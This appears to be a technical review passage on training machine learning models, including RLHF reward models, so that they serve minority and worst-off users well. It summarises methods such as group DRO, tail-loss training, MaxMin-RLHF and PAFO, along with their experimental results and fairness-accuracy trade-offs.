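In some applications, cases are plentiful but labels are hard to get. A hospital may have thousands of scans but little time for a doctor to read them. An active learning algorithm starts with the unlabelled cases and requests labels only where they would be informative. For the threshold rule in the previous section, 59 random labelled examples were enough for an error of 5%. An active algorithm can sort 59 unlabelled examples by size and use binary search to find where the label changes, which takes six labels.

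For more complex rules, the algorithm keeps every rule that is still plausible and asks for labels only on inputs where these rules disagree. The number of labels this saves depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. Some rules differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of inputs. If the inputs where any of these rules disagree with each other make up a fraction 2r of the total, then θ = 2. In the worst case, θ is 1/ε and active learning saves no labels.

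An obvious way to serve k users is to pool their cases and run active learning on the pool. The pooled error then has to be below ε/k to guarantee an error below ε for each user, and Zhang shows that the disagreement coefficient of the pool can be k times that of any single user. Zhang's algorithm avoids this by solving a series of multi-user problems with ever smaller target errors. If the best rule is nearly perfect, it needs about

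θ (d + k) ln(1/ε)

labels, where θ is the largest coefficient of any user, and a matching lower bound shows that this is optimal. An earlier algorithm needed dk in place of d + k. With 1,000 users, d = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and θ = 2, the new formula gives 12,000 labels, compared with 40,000 for random sampling.

The advantage becomes small when the best rule makes many errors. For ν = 25% and the same θ, the requirement rises to about 212,000 labels, compared with 240,000 for random sampling. Almost half of the 212,000 come from the unavoidable kν/ε² term described in the previous section.

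### New data and reweighted data

Developers can use a user's weight to set how many new examples they collect from that user, or how much the user's existing examples count in training. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, analyse both options for groups. Their simplest algorithm measures each group's loss on a fixed comparison set, draws one new example from the group with the highest loss and takes one gradient step on it. In the example with groups A and B, if θ starts at 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, θ moves to 0.28, 0.42 and 0.54. Group A then has the higher loss, so θ moves back to 0.43. Because θ keeps moving back and forth around 0.5, the algorithm returns the average of all the θ values.

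For convex losses, such as those of linear and logistic regression, they prove that after T steps the expected loss of the worst group is at most

lowest possible worst-group loss + WL/√T + 2R

W is the largest distance that the parameters can move from their starting point, L is the steepest slope of any group's loss, and R is the largest gap between a group's measured loss and its true loss. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the second term, but only a larger comparison set reduces R, which depends mainly on the smallest group. If the developers redraw old examples instead of collecting new ones, the same kind of bound holds only for the loss on the old data. A group with 20 examples can then have a low training loss but a high loss on new cases.

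AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm from the 1990s, also works with a fixed training set. Chen and colleagues contrast it with their own method. Both raise weights after errors, but AdaBoost weights individual training examples, while their method weights users and then collects new examples.

Reweighting has a further problem in large neural networks, which can often fit all of their training data. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% on every training example. The loss on each example is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. Giving a minority ten times the weight raises the weighted loss on each of its examples to only 0.01, so training hardly changes. The network may still be wrong on 40% of the minority's new cases, but an algorithm that sets weights from training loss cannot detect this, because that loss is near zero for everyone. A new example whose right answer gets a probability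 of only 10% has a loss of 2.3, more than two thousand times the loss on a training example.

The weights matter again if something prevents the network from fitting every example, such as early stopping or a penalty on large parameters. Measuring each group's error on held-out data at least shows developers which groups need help. Reweighting can work in practice, as balanced sampling did on the toxic-comment task in *WILDS*.

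### Min-max training for groups and devices

Agnostic federated learning, one of several versions of min-max training, was introduced in 2019 and trains a shared model for the worst mixture of the participating devices' data. Unless developers restrict the mixtures, the worst one consists of a single device's data, so the method protects the worst-served device. But a phone with only ten test cases may have the highest measured error by chance, and the method would then give its data too much weight.

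q-fair federated learning, from 2020, is milder. It raises each device's loss to the power q + 1 before averaging, so ordinary training corresponds to q = 0, and the objective approaches min-max as q grows. In the gradient, a device's weight is multiplied by its loss to the power q. A device with a loss of 0.8 therefore counts four times as much as one with a loss of 0.2 if q = 1, and 16 times as much if q = 2. No device can take all the weight as long as q is finite and the others still have some loss.

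In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which applies the exponential weight update to neural networks trained on data with known groups. Each training step multiplies a group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss) and then updates the network on the weighted loss. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, and one has a constant loss of 0.6 while the others stay at 0.2. With η = 0.1, the first group's weight grows by about 4% per step relative to each of the others, and after 50 steps it holds 71% of the total weight.

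Later work reduced the computation this requires. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) treats training as a two-player game in which the model and the weights are both updated from noisy samples. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) needs only one example per step, so only one group's loss is available at a time. Dividing that loss by the probability of picking the group would give an unbiased estimate, but a loss of 1 from a group picked 1% of the time would then count as 100, and the weights would swing sharply. The method therefore uses a slightly biased estimate that varies less.

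*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) presents a method for dividing a fixed number of new examples among groups. The method uses all earlier examples to choose which group to sample next, so that harder groups are sampled more. Abernethy and colleagues object that the method has no guaranteed rate of convergence and that one of the assumptions in its proof often fails in practice.

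The new algorithms were tested on existing records, with groups defined by country, a community's majority race, or age. On two small datasets of just under 2,000 records each, the loss of the worst-served group fell during training, while the losses of the other groups typically rose. The results were close to those of the min-max method by Diana and colleagues, which fully retrains the model in every round, whereas the new algorithm takes a single gradient step. These two tests used the same records for training and evaluation, so they show only that the algorithm reduces the worst-served group's loss on the data it was trained on.

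In a third test, the researchers predicted hospital readmission from 101,766 records of diabetes patients, holding out one third of the records. The algorithm lowered the error for the two oldest age groups compared with standard training. It also helped the worst-served group when the researchers used a small neural network, though they have no proof for that case. They suggest drawing some of the examples from the whole population to stop one very hard group from dominating training.

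### Users who leave

Users can also change the training data by leaving. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, argue that badly served users are more likely to give up on a product. They then supply less data, the next model serves their group worse, and more of them leave. In their model, a group has in the next period

(current users × share who stay) + new users

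and the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose that 1,000 new users join each of two groups per period, and that users leave at a rate equal to their error rate. A group's size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate. With errors of 10% and 50%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,000 users. The badly served group supplies a sixth of the data, although just as many of its members try the product.

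A gap can open even between groups that start out equal. Suppose a model estimates one number, which one group wants to be −1 and the other +1. The loss is the squared distance, and a share e^(−loss) of users stay. At an estimate of zero, both groups have a loss of 1. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the estimate moves towards it, its loss falls and more of its members stay. Near equality, the imbalance grows by about 10% per period. In general, whether the imbalance grows depends on how strongly one group's gain hurts the other and how readily users leave. If few users leave over small losses, the groups can remain equal.

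*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) uses a similar model, in which members of two groups stay or leave depending on the decisions they receive, and a fairness constraint links those decisions.

### Training on the highest losses

Developers often do not know which groups their users belong to, so they cannot weight the groups directly. Hashimoto and colleagues weight the examples with the highest losses instead. For a threshold η, which here is a level of loss, they minimise the average of

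(loss − η)² over all examples, counting examples with a loss below η as zero

With η = 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.01 and 1, so the first example has no effect on training and the third contributes 100 times as much as the second. Developers have to choose η, or equivalently the size of the smallest group they want to protect. For a suitable choice, the objective gives an upper limit on the average loss of every group of at least that size, whoever its members are.

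The limit is close to the true worst-group loss if losses differ mainly between groups. If every group has some easy and some hard cases, the highest losses come from all groups, and the method may protect no group in particular. Mislabelled examples also have high losses, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether a method can ignore them without also ignoring minorities. They consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

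In one simulation, two groups of equal size started with similar accuracy. With standard training, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Training on the highest losses kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested an autocomplete system on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets in five mixtures of the two, once with standard training and once on the highest losses. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with one of the models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used the answers to simulate how the groups would grow or shrink. Under standard training, median satisfaction in the African-American English group was 3.7 and about 70% would have stayed. With training on the highest losses, these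 figures rose to 4.0 and 85%, while those for the Standard American English group fell slightly.

If retention stayed at 85% instead of 70%, the same number of new users would sustain a group twice as large, because half the share of users would leave in each period. But the workers were not necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed, and their saying they would stop using a system does not show that they would actually stop. The study shows how departures could amplify a gap in accuracy, but does not measure how often this happens in real products.

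### A comparison on shopping and film data

In a January 2025 study for Amazon, *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues compared several of these methods. They trained a network to predict the next item a person would view or rate. The Retailrocket dataset has 22,178 users of an online shop, and the MovieLens dataset has 6,040 people who rated films. They grouped users by how popular their items were and by the length of their history, and tested the network on the last item in each user's history. The score is 1 if that item comes first among the recommendations, 0.5 if it comes third, and 0 if it is not in the top 20.

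Besides group DRO, they tested streaming DRO, which smooths each group's loss over successive training batches. Their tail-loss method doesn't require groups. It averages the loss over each user's history and trains only on the users with the highest averages in each batch, so one hard item is less likely to put a user in the tail. With a batch of 128 users and a tail of 25%, it would train on 32 of them.

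| Method | Retailrocket, short histories | Retailrocket, all | MovieLens, long histories | MovieLens, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.186 | 0.223 | 0.131 | 0.197 |
| Group DRO, groups by popularity | 0.194 | 0.230 | 0.131 | 0.200 |
| Group DRO, groups by length | 0.201 | 0.236 | 0.145 | 0.203 |
| Streaming DRO, groups by length | 0.202 | 0.237 | 0.143 | 0.202 |
| Tail loss, no groups | 0.207 | 0.241 | 0.143 | 0.204 |

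With users grouped by short and long histories, the tail loss raised the lowest-scoring group's score on Retailrocket by 11% and the overall score by 8%. Group DRO did less well when its groups were based on popularity, because the worst-served users differed from the others mainly in the length of their history. Acharya and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer methods that don't need groups.

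The MovieLens results support this advice less clearly. When the researchers divided users only by length of history, group DRO often did better than the tail loss. With one such division, group DRO raised the score for users with long histories from 0.131 to 0.147, while the tail loss raised it to 0.137. But few users had long histories, and neither gain was statistically significant. Developers who know which groups are badly served may still benefit from using that knowledge.

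In one MovieLens experiment, fixed weights inversely proportional to group size lowered the score for all three groups, including the smallest, and reduced the overall score from 0.196 to 0.162. Adaptive weights have the advantage of depending on which users have high losses rather than on which users are rare.

Methods aimed at the worst-served users also raised the overall score, which is surprising because standard training minimises the average loss. One possible reason is that the network trains on a loss but the test uses a ranking score, and the two need not improve together. The comparison also somewhat favours the new methods. The researchers tried ten settings of the tail loss and five of group DRO, and kept the one with the best overall score on validation data, while standard training had no such setting to tune. This tuning could account for part of the small gains on MovieLens,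 but probably not for all of the gains on Retailrocket.

The study cannot show whether any method helped the worst-served user. With one test item per user, most users score at or near zero under every method, so only averages over groups are informative.

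## Language models trained on the preferences of different users

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences in two stages, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Both stages can disadvantage users with minority tastes.

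### Why one reward model follows the majority

Suppose 85% of users always prefer a short answer to a long one, and the other 15% always prefer the long one. A reward model with no information about the user gives each answer a single score. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing the short answer equals its share of the choices, so the short answer scores ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, higher. The model therefore ranks the majority's preferred answer first for every user, but the gap between the scores is smaller than it would be if all users agreed.

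The second stage can remove that trace. Developers penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model, which is its own earlier version. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, use the standard form of this penalty, under which the best language model for a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for response y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 1, the trained model gives the short one 85% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of the short answer are (0.85/0.15)^10, or about 34 million to one, so the minority almost never gets a long answer.

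In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model cannot match the preferences of groups that differ. For example, if group A picks response y over y′ 90% of the time and group B picks it 10% of the time, any single prediction is off by at least 40 percentage points for one of the groups, however much data the model is trained on.

### Training for the worst-off group

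Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Divide the people who made the choices into groups, using known membership or by clustering their choices.
2. Fit a separate reward model r_u to each group u.
3. Train one language model π to maximise the smallest value, over the groups, of

(average of r_u over the responses of π) − β × (distance of π from π_ref)

This is the same min-max game as before, with reward in place of error. All users get responses from the same language model π, so the model is not personalised.

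The worst-off group is hard to identify because choices reveal only the differences between a group's scores, not their level. If developers added 5 to every score in one group's reward model, the model would predict the same choices, but the group might no longer count as the worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every group's reward is a linear function of the same known features of a response. This assumption makes the comparison between groups well defined, but groups with equal scores may still not be equally satisfied.

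A small group also supplies little data for its own reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original paper in which a language model writes film reviews for a majority that likes positive reviews and a minority that likes concise ones. The minority did about as well as the majority only when it made up around 20% of the population, and its score fell as its share shrank. Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's choices and gives each group its own weights on those features. The bound on a group's estimation error then shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it. For a group with 1% of the data, this makes the main term in the bound ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

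The comparison of the two methods used film reviews, where the minority and majority had slightly different tastes, and school mathematics problems, where the minority mainly wanted guiding questions and the majority mainly wanted brevity. The table gives the minority's mean score. Training on the true rewards would give 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared features |
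|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own and sharing features constrained its reward model. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so some of these differences are probably due to chance in training.

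Optimising for the worst-off group requires extra data, because developers must first identify that group. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples sufficient for this grows with the inverse fourth power of a gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies the number by 16. Distinguishing two groups that are almost equally badly off therefore takes a very large number of examples, though confusing them also does less harm.

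Group robust preference optimisation, which Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues published in 2024, trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high, much as group DRO does. Zhao and colleagues mention a 2026 method, P-GRPO, that normalises the training signal separately within each preference group, which can help groups with small score differences keep their influence on training.

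### Specialist models and distillation

With PAFO, published in June 2026, Zhao and colleagues aim for a Pareto improvement instead of the best worst case. They want to help users with minority tastes without making the majority worse off.

The researchers used two datasets. One of them, DSP, has five responses to each prompt, each in a different style. They simulated 500 users and gave each a favourite style. The majority consists of the 60% of users who prefer academic responses and the 25% who prefer business responses. Literary, entertaining and plain responses are each the favourite of 5% of users. In every comparison, the user picks the response in their favourite style over one in another style, chosen at random from the other four.

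A standard reward model with no information about the user was right 78.76% of the time for the majority and 31.47% for the minority. With a minority of 15%, the average should be 0.85 × 78.76 + 0.15 × 31.47 = 71.67%, which matches the overall accuracy that Zhao and colleagues report.

The standard model's accuracy for minority users, 31.47%, is far below chance because of how the data is designed. A model that recognised all five styles and ranked them by popularity would be only 25% accurate for these users. Two of the four possible alternatives to a minority user's preferred style are the popular styles, and the model would get both wrong. The other two are minority styles, on which it would be right half the time on average. The standard model comes close to this 25%, so its main failing is that it does not distinguish between users.

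PAFO trains a model that can, in three steps:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's choices. It takes in a learned vector for the user and some of the user's earlier choices. This model serves as the specialist for the majority.
2. For each minority group, continue training a copy on that group's choices alone, which gives a specialist for the group.
3. Start a final model from one of the minority specialists and train it on everyone's choices, using the appropriate specialist's predictions as additional targets. Training one model to reproduce another's predictions is called distillation.

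The loss in the last step is

α × (Bradley-Terry loss) + (1 − α) × (distillation loss)

Suppose the final model gives the user's choice a probability of 62%, and the specialist gives it 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes up the difference between the two responses' scores with a strength of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and keeps pushing until the probability reaches 100%. The distillation loss pushes with a strength of 0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26 and stops at 88%. The final model therefore learns how clear-cut each choice is for that kind of user, as well as which response the user chose. The final model needs group labels only during training.

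The other dataset, Personal-LLM, has 100 simulated users, whose tastes are mixtures of ten existing reward models. Its minority is the 15 users whose choices agreed least with those of the others. The table gives accuracies in per cent. VPL and GPO are earlier methods that infer a user's taste from past choices. "Regularisation" means penalising differences between users.

| Method | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
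|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 31.47 | 78.76 | 56.67 | 87.88 |
| VPL | 30.91 | 77.18 | 50.33 | 86.71 |
| GPO | 33.73 | 78.22 | 34.00 | 88.82 |
| User conditioning alone | 69.67 | 78.40 | 70.33 | 89.29 |
| Conditioning with regularisation | 69.13 | 78.98 | 71.33 | 90.06 |
| Conditioning with reweighting | 72.73 | 76.38 | 73.33 | 90.12 |
| Minority specialists alone | 82.73 | 49.41 | 86.67 | 74.47 |
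| PAFO | 74.47 | 78.72 | 75.00 | 91.06 |

Most of the improvement in minority accuracy comes from telling the model who the user is. On DSP, user conditioning alone raises minority accuracy by 38.2 points, and the specialists and distillation add 4.8. On Personal-LLM, the figures are 13.7 and 4.7 points. The specialists are more accurate than the final model for the minority but far less accurate for everyone else. The final model keeps about a third of the specialists' gain on each dataset, with no meaningful loss of accuracy for the majority.

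Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the last step separately. When they took all distillation targets from the majority's specialist, minority accuracy on DSP stayed at 69.60%. When they replaced distillation with more ordinary training on the choices, it fell to 67.40%. On Personal-LLM, ordinary training reached 73.67% for the minority, only 1.33 points below PAFO's 75.00%, so distillation mattered much less there.

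Some of the differences between methods are small enough to be due to chance. With 20 test comparisons per user, PAFO leads reweighting by five comparisons out of 300 for the Personal-LLM minority and 26 out of 1,500 for the DSP minority. The published results do not include a measure of variation between training runs. PAFO's lead over reweighting is clearer for the DSP majority, at 199 comparisons out of 8,500.

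The comparison with reweighting was also narrow. The researchers gave minority examples 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3 times the weight of others. Even a factor of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight only from 15% to about 19%, and equal shares would require a factor of 5.7. Among the settings that improved fairness, they reported the one that was best for the majority. Stronger reweighting might have helped the minority more, but at greater harm to the majority.

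PAFO also has a theoretical argument behind it. If a model can still improve for every group at once, following some weighted combination of the groups' gradients will improve it for all of them, but calculating the weights at every step is too slow for a large model. Zhao and colleagues show that distillation follows a similar combination, plus an error term, with more weight on groups for which the final model lags behind the group's specialist. But their proof assumes that, on every example, the specialist gives the user's choice at least as high a probability as the final model does. A specialist trained on few examples will sometimes not meet this condition, so the case for PAFO rests on the experiments.

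The researchers constructed the user groups in those experiments. The simulated DSP users never contradict themselves, and each belongs to exactly one known type. PAFO still beat user conditioning when the researchers defined the minority as 10% or 20% of users instead of 15%, so its advantage does not depend on the exact boundary. Developers with real users would still have to infer which users share a taste, using choices that are partly random.

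### Extra weight for users who are hard to learn

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling, which needs no groups. It models each user's reward as a weighted sum of two scoring functions shared by all users. The system learns starting weights that suit most people, then adjusts them for each user with one training step on that user's choices. During training, it uses a tenth of a user's choices for this adjustment and the rest to calculate a loss L_i for user i, which measures how well the adjustment worked.

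Cai and colleagues then multiply each user's loss by

σ((L_i − τ) / γ)

where σ is the logistic function, τ is the loss that a chosen share ρ of the users in a training batch exceed, and γ controls how sharply the weight rises. With γ = 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.5 above τ gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27. In the main experiments ρ is one half and each batch contains just two users, so the method mainly favours whichever of the two has the higher loss. If their losses are 0.5 and 0.9 and τ lies halfway between, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60, a mild correction.

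The reweighting had a correspondingly small effect. Cai and colleagues tested it on 1,287 people from PRISM, a collection of real conversations in which people from many countries rated responses. For the bottom 10% of users in the training set, accuracy was 37.9% with the reweighting and 37.5% without it, and both figures varied by 1.3 points between random splits of the data. For users outside the training set, the figures were 37.9% and 37.2%, with a spread of just under one point. These are averages over 20 splits, which are steadier than results from a single split, so the gain may be real, but it is less than one point. Learning good starting weights mattered more, as accuracy for the bottom 10% of training users fell to 35.9% without it.

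Focusing training more narrowly on the worst-served users did not help them. With batches of eight users, setting ρ to 10% gave lower accuracy than setting it to 50%, both overall and for the bottom 10% of users. Ten percent of eight is less than one user, so at that setting training follows only the user with the highest loss in each batch. That may often be someone whose inconsistent choices offer little to learn from.

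Chance explains much of why earlier methods score about 38% for the bottom tenth of users, which looks worse than guessing. Cai and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the methods cannot handle unusual preferences. They do not state how many test comparisons each person has, but Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, count a median of 15 in PRISM's own test split, with a range from 8 to 32. If each person had 15 comparisons and a true accuracy of 64.9%, the standard error would be 12.3 points, and the bottom tenth would appear to score 64.9 − 1.755 × 12.3 = 43.3%. Chance alone would therefore account for about 22 of the 27 points between the average user and the bottom tenth.

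The other five points suggest real differences between users. If true accuracies follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of about nine points would produce the observed 37.9%, and the tenth of users with the lowest true accuracy would average about 49%. So the model may do no better than chance for these users, but there is little evidence that it is systematically wrong about their preferences. Several of a person's comparisons can also come from the same turn of a conversation and share a response, which makes the scores noisier and leaves even less of the gap to be explained by real differences between users.

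Reddit TLDR, the study's other dataset, contains people's choices between two summaries of a post. It has about 3,750 choices per person but only 40 people. Half of the choices are for testing, so the standard error of each person's measured accuracy is about one percentage point, and chance lowers the measured accuracy of the bottom 10% by only about two points. Meta Reward Modeling again did better for the bottom 10% than the methods it was compared with, but that group is only four people, too few to show how a method treats unusual users in general.

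### Eight methods compared user by user

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods and reports the accuracy for each user. Its version of Personal-LLM treats eight existing reward models as users. Seven mostly agree with each other, but a majority vote predicts user 8's choices only 33% of the time. The table gives the results in per cent, with averages calculated from the individual figures, and leaves out the untrained starting model.

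| Method | Average | Worst user | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 72 | 35 | 35 |
| Shared model with the user's number in the prompt | 73 | 36 | 36 |
| VPL | 72 | 35 | 35 |
| GPO | 72 | 46 | 81 |
| Examples of the user's choices in the prompt | 49 | 33 | 60 |
| Separate model for each user | 81 | 71 | 71 |
| Learned vector for each user | 84 | 57 | 57 |

Learned vectors have the highest average accuracy, but separate models are 14 points more accurate for the worst user. Although user 8 has enough data, the shared parameters suit the other seven users better, and a vector can only partly make up for that. GPO has the same average as the shared model, but its accuracy is distributed very differently across users. It is the most accurate method for user 8 and is below chance for users 2 and 7.

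The choice between the two best methods also depends on whether personalisation must leave no user worse off. Learned vectors are a Pareto improvement on the shared model, because seven users gain accuracy and the eighth keeps the same accuracy. Separate models give user 8 the highest accuracy, but they break this requirement because users 2 and 3 lose two and five points respectively compared with the shared model.

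The benefit of personalisation depends on how much users disagree. On a dataset with sharply opposed simulated tastes, the shared model stayed at chance with 50,000 examples, while learned vectors reached 86%. On summaries judged by five real people, the shared model reached 64%, separate models 62% and learned vectors 68%. A majority vote predicted 81% to 87% of each person's choices, which left little for personalisation to add. The amount of data matters too. With only 1,000 examples of the opposed tastes, separate models reached 74% and learned vectors 55%.

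GPO was by far the best method for new users. It reached 83% accuracy with 30 choices from a new user, and with 100 it reached 85%, the same as separate models trained on the full dataset.

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already recognised unsafe responses well, trained it further on users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. On the dataset where users had opposed tastes, accuracy on safety questions fell from 92% to 82% when each user had a separate model, and to 70% when one shared model was trained on everyone's choices without identifying who made them. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 84% to 77% with separate models and to 58% with the shared one. On the other two datasets, the shared model was also less accurate on safety than the separate models.

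These results don't suggest that personalisation caused the damage. Further training on people's preferences seems to degrade what the model learned earlier, and contradictory choices from unidentified users appear to make this worse. The shared model also learned from more examples than any separate model, which could explain part of the difference. Developers need to check safety after either kind of training.

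### What the choices of different users reveal

Several of these methods combine shared features with personal weights, so one user's choices help the system serve another. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) examines when the choices contain enough information for this. Kang models user i's reward as λ_i · φ(x, y), where φ is an unknown list of features that all users share and λ_i is the user's list of weights.

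Suppose the two features are humour and detail. If all users weight them equally, their choices reveal only the sum of the two. If half care only about humour and half only about detail, the choices reveal each feature separately. Kang's condition is that users' weights must between them cover every direction in the features that could change which response is best. It holds whenever the matrix

G = average over users of λ_i λ_iᵀ

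is invertible. With equal weights of (1, 1) for everybody, G has a determinant of 0 and is not invertible. With half the users at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), its determinant is 0.25.

When the condition holds, a system can simply act on its current best estimate and refit after each choice. The total reward it loses compared with always giving users their best response stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. Both results assume that each user's best response beats the next best by a fixed margin on every prompt, an assumption that real tastes are unlikely to meet.

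Kang describes diversity as necessary and sufficient, including for learning from a fixed set of recorded choices. However, the theorem about recorded choices assumes the margin but not diversity. The example suggests why diversity may not be needed there. If every user weights humour and detail equally, their choices reveal only the sum of the two, but the system needs only that sum to serve them. The missing information matters when a new user likes detail and dislikes humour. Diversity among existing users is therefore most valuable to atypical newcomers. The theorems do not cover these newcomers because they concern a fixed set of users.

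The condition can also be only barely met. If 99% of users care only about humour and 1% only about detail, G is still invertible, but everything the system learns about detail comes from that 1%. The theorem guarantees eventual success but gives little indication of how long those users must wait. In Kang's simulation, ten users with ten features made 400,000 choices in total. The losses levelled off well before the end, but 40,000 choices per person is far more than people usually supply.

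Real people's recorded choices may contain less usable personal information than the simulations suggest. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, a large international dataset, they used data from 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The result was the same for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, and adapting to a new user from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. They found no reliable gain on PRISM either.

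Faulty data preparation inflated the accuracy of LoRe, an earlier method of this kind from 2025 that uses shared features and personal weights. Its released code formatted chosen and rejected responses differently, so a model could score about 98% by recognising the format. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell to about 59%. Cai and colleagues' scores of around 65% on PRISM show no sign of the same fault, but their gain from personalisation is also small. With the same underlying model, their method reached 64.9%, compared with 64.4% for a reward model with no information about the user.

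Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find personal tastes by adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with two groups of users wanting opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, with no more data per person. If PRISM's users had disagreed that strongly and that simply, the method would probably have detected it. It could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that depend on the subject of the conversation.

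## What a guarantee for every user costs

Improving a model for its worst-served users often lowers average accuracy, by an amount that depends on both the training method and how much users disagree. Some users also have to supply far more data than others, people who submit false labels can divert effort from honest users, and protecting privacy makes it harder to learn from unusual users.

### Early measurements of the loss in average accuracy

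Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, trained neural networks to predict from clinical notes which intensive-care patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The averages below weight each patient equally.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 19.0% |
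| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Min-max | 76.2% | 72.6% |

Switching from standard training to equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy by almost five points for each point of average accuracy lost, while switching from equal sampling to min-max training raised it by less than two.

Much of this loss comes from using death to define the groups. The standard model did badly on patients who died, presumably because it seldom predicted death. Predicting more of these deaths means more false alarms for survivors, and nobody knows in advance which group a patient belongs to. Martinez and colleagues also predicted income, with groups based on sex and ethnicity, and found hardly any trade-off. With logistic regression, min-max training lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 84.5% and left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 80.6%.

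Diana and colleagues measured the trade-off in more detail by varying their limit on the largest group error. They also did this for false positives in models that used Florida arrest records to predict who would reoffend within two years. The model with the lowest overall error wrongly predicted reoffending for about 37% of the non-reoffenders in the worst-affected group. When they limited this rate to 5% in every group, the overall error was 39%. A limit of zero, which a model can meet by never predicting reoffending, raised the overall error to 44%.

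If developers can use randomised models, the trade-off curve is convex, because mixing two models at random gives every point on the line between them. The first reductions in the worst-served group's loss therefore raise the average loss least. In the earlier example with a single parameter θ, group B supplies 10% of the data and standard training settles at θ = 0.1. Moving θ to 0.2 lowers B's loss from 0.81 to 0.64 and raises the average loss only from 0.09 to 0.10. Moving it from 0.4 to the min-max solution of 0.5 lowers B's loss from 0.36 to 0.25 but raises the average from 0.18 to 0.25. Stopping at 0.3 gives 57% of the full reduction in B's loss with 25% of the full increase in the average.

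### Forced and avoidable losses

A loss is unavoidable only if the model is already on the Pareto frontier, where no change would help one group without hurting another. Martinez and colleagues worked out when groups conflict on this frontier, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule. If group a has weight μ_a in training, the best prediction for an input x is

h(x) = Σ μ_a p(x | a) p(y | x, a) / Σ μ_a p(x | a)

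Here p(x | a) is how common input x is in group a, and p(y | x, a) is the probability of label y for that input in that group. The prediction is a weighted average of the groups' label probabilities, and a group loses accuracy when its own probabilities differ from this average. The weights make no difference if all groups have the same label probabilities for every input. They also make no difference if the input reveals the group, because the average then contains only that group's probabilities.

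A personalised model can take the user's identity as an input, so with enough data and capacity there is no forced trade-off between worst-user and average accuracy. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) analyses how far a model trained on limited data can fall short of the fairness-accuracy frontier. The shortfall affects groups unequally, so developers also have to decide how to divide the sample between groups.

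Several recent experiments found little or no loss in average accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares methods of balancing the classes in training on four image and text benchmarks. Most methods changed average accuracy very little compared with their effect on worst-group accuracy. The exception was discarding examples until the classes were equal in size, which left too little data.

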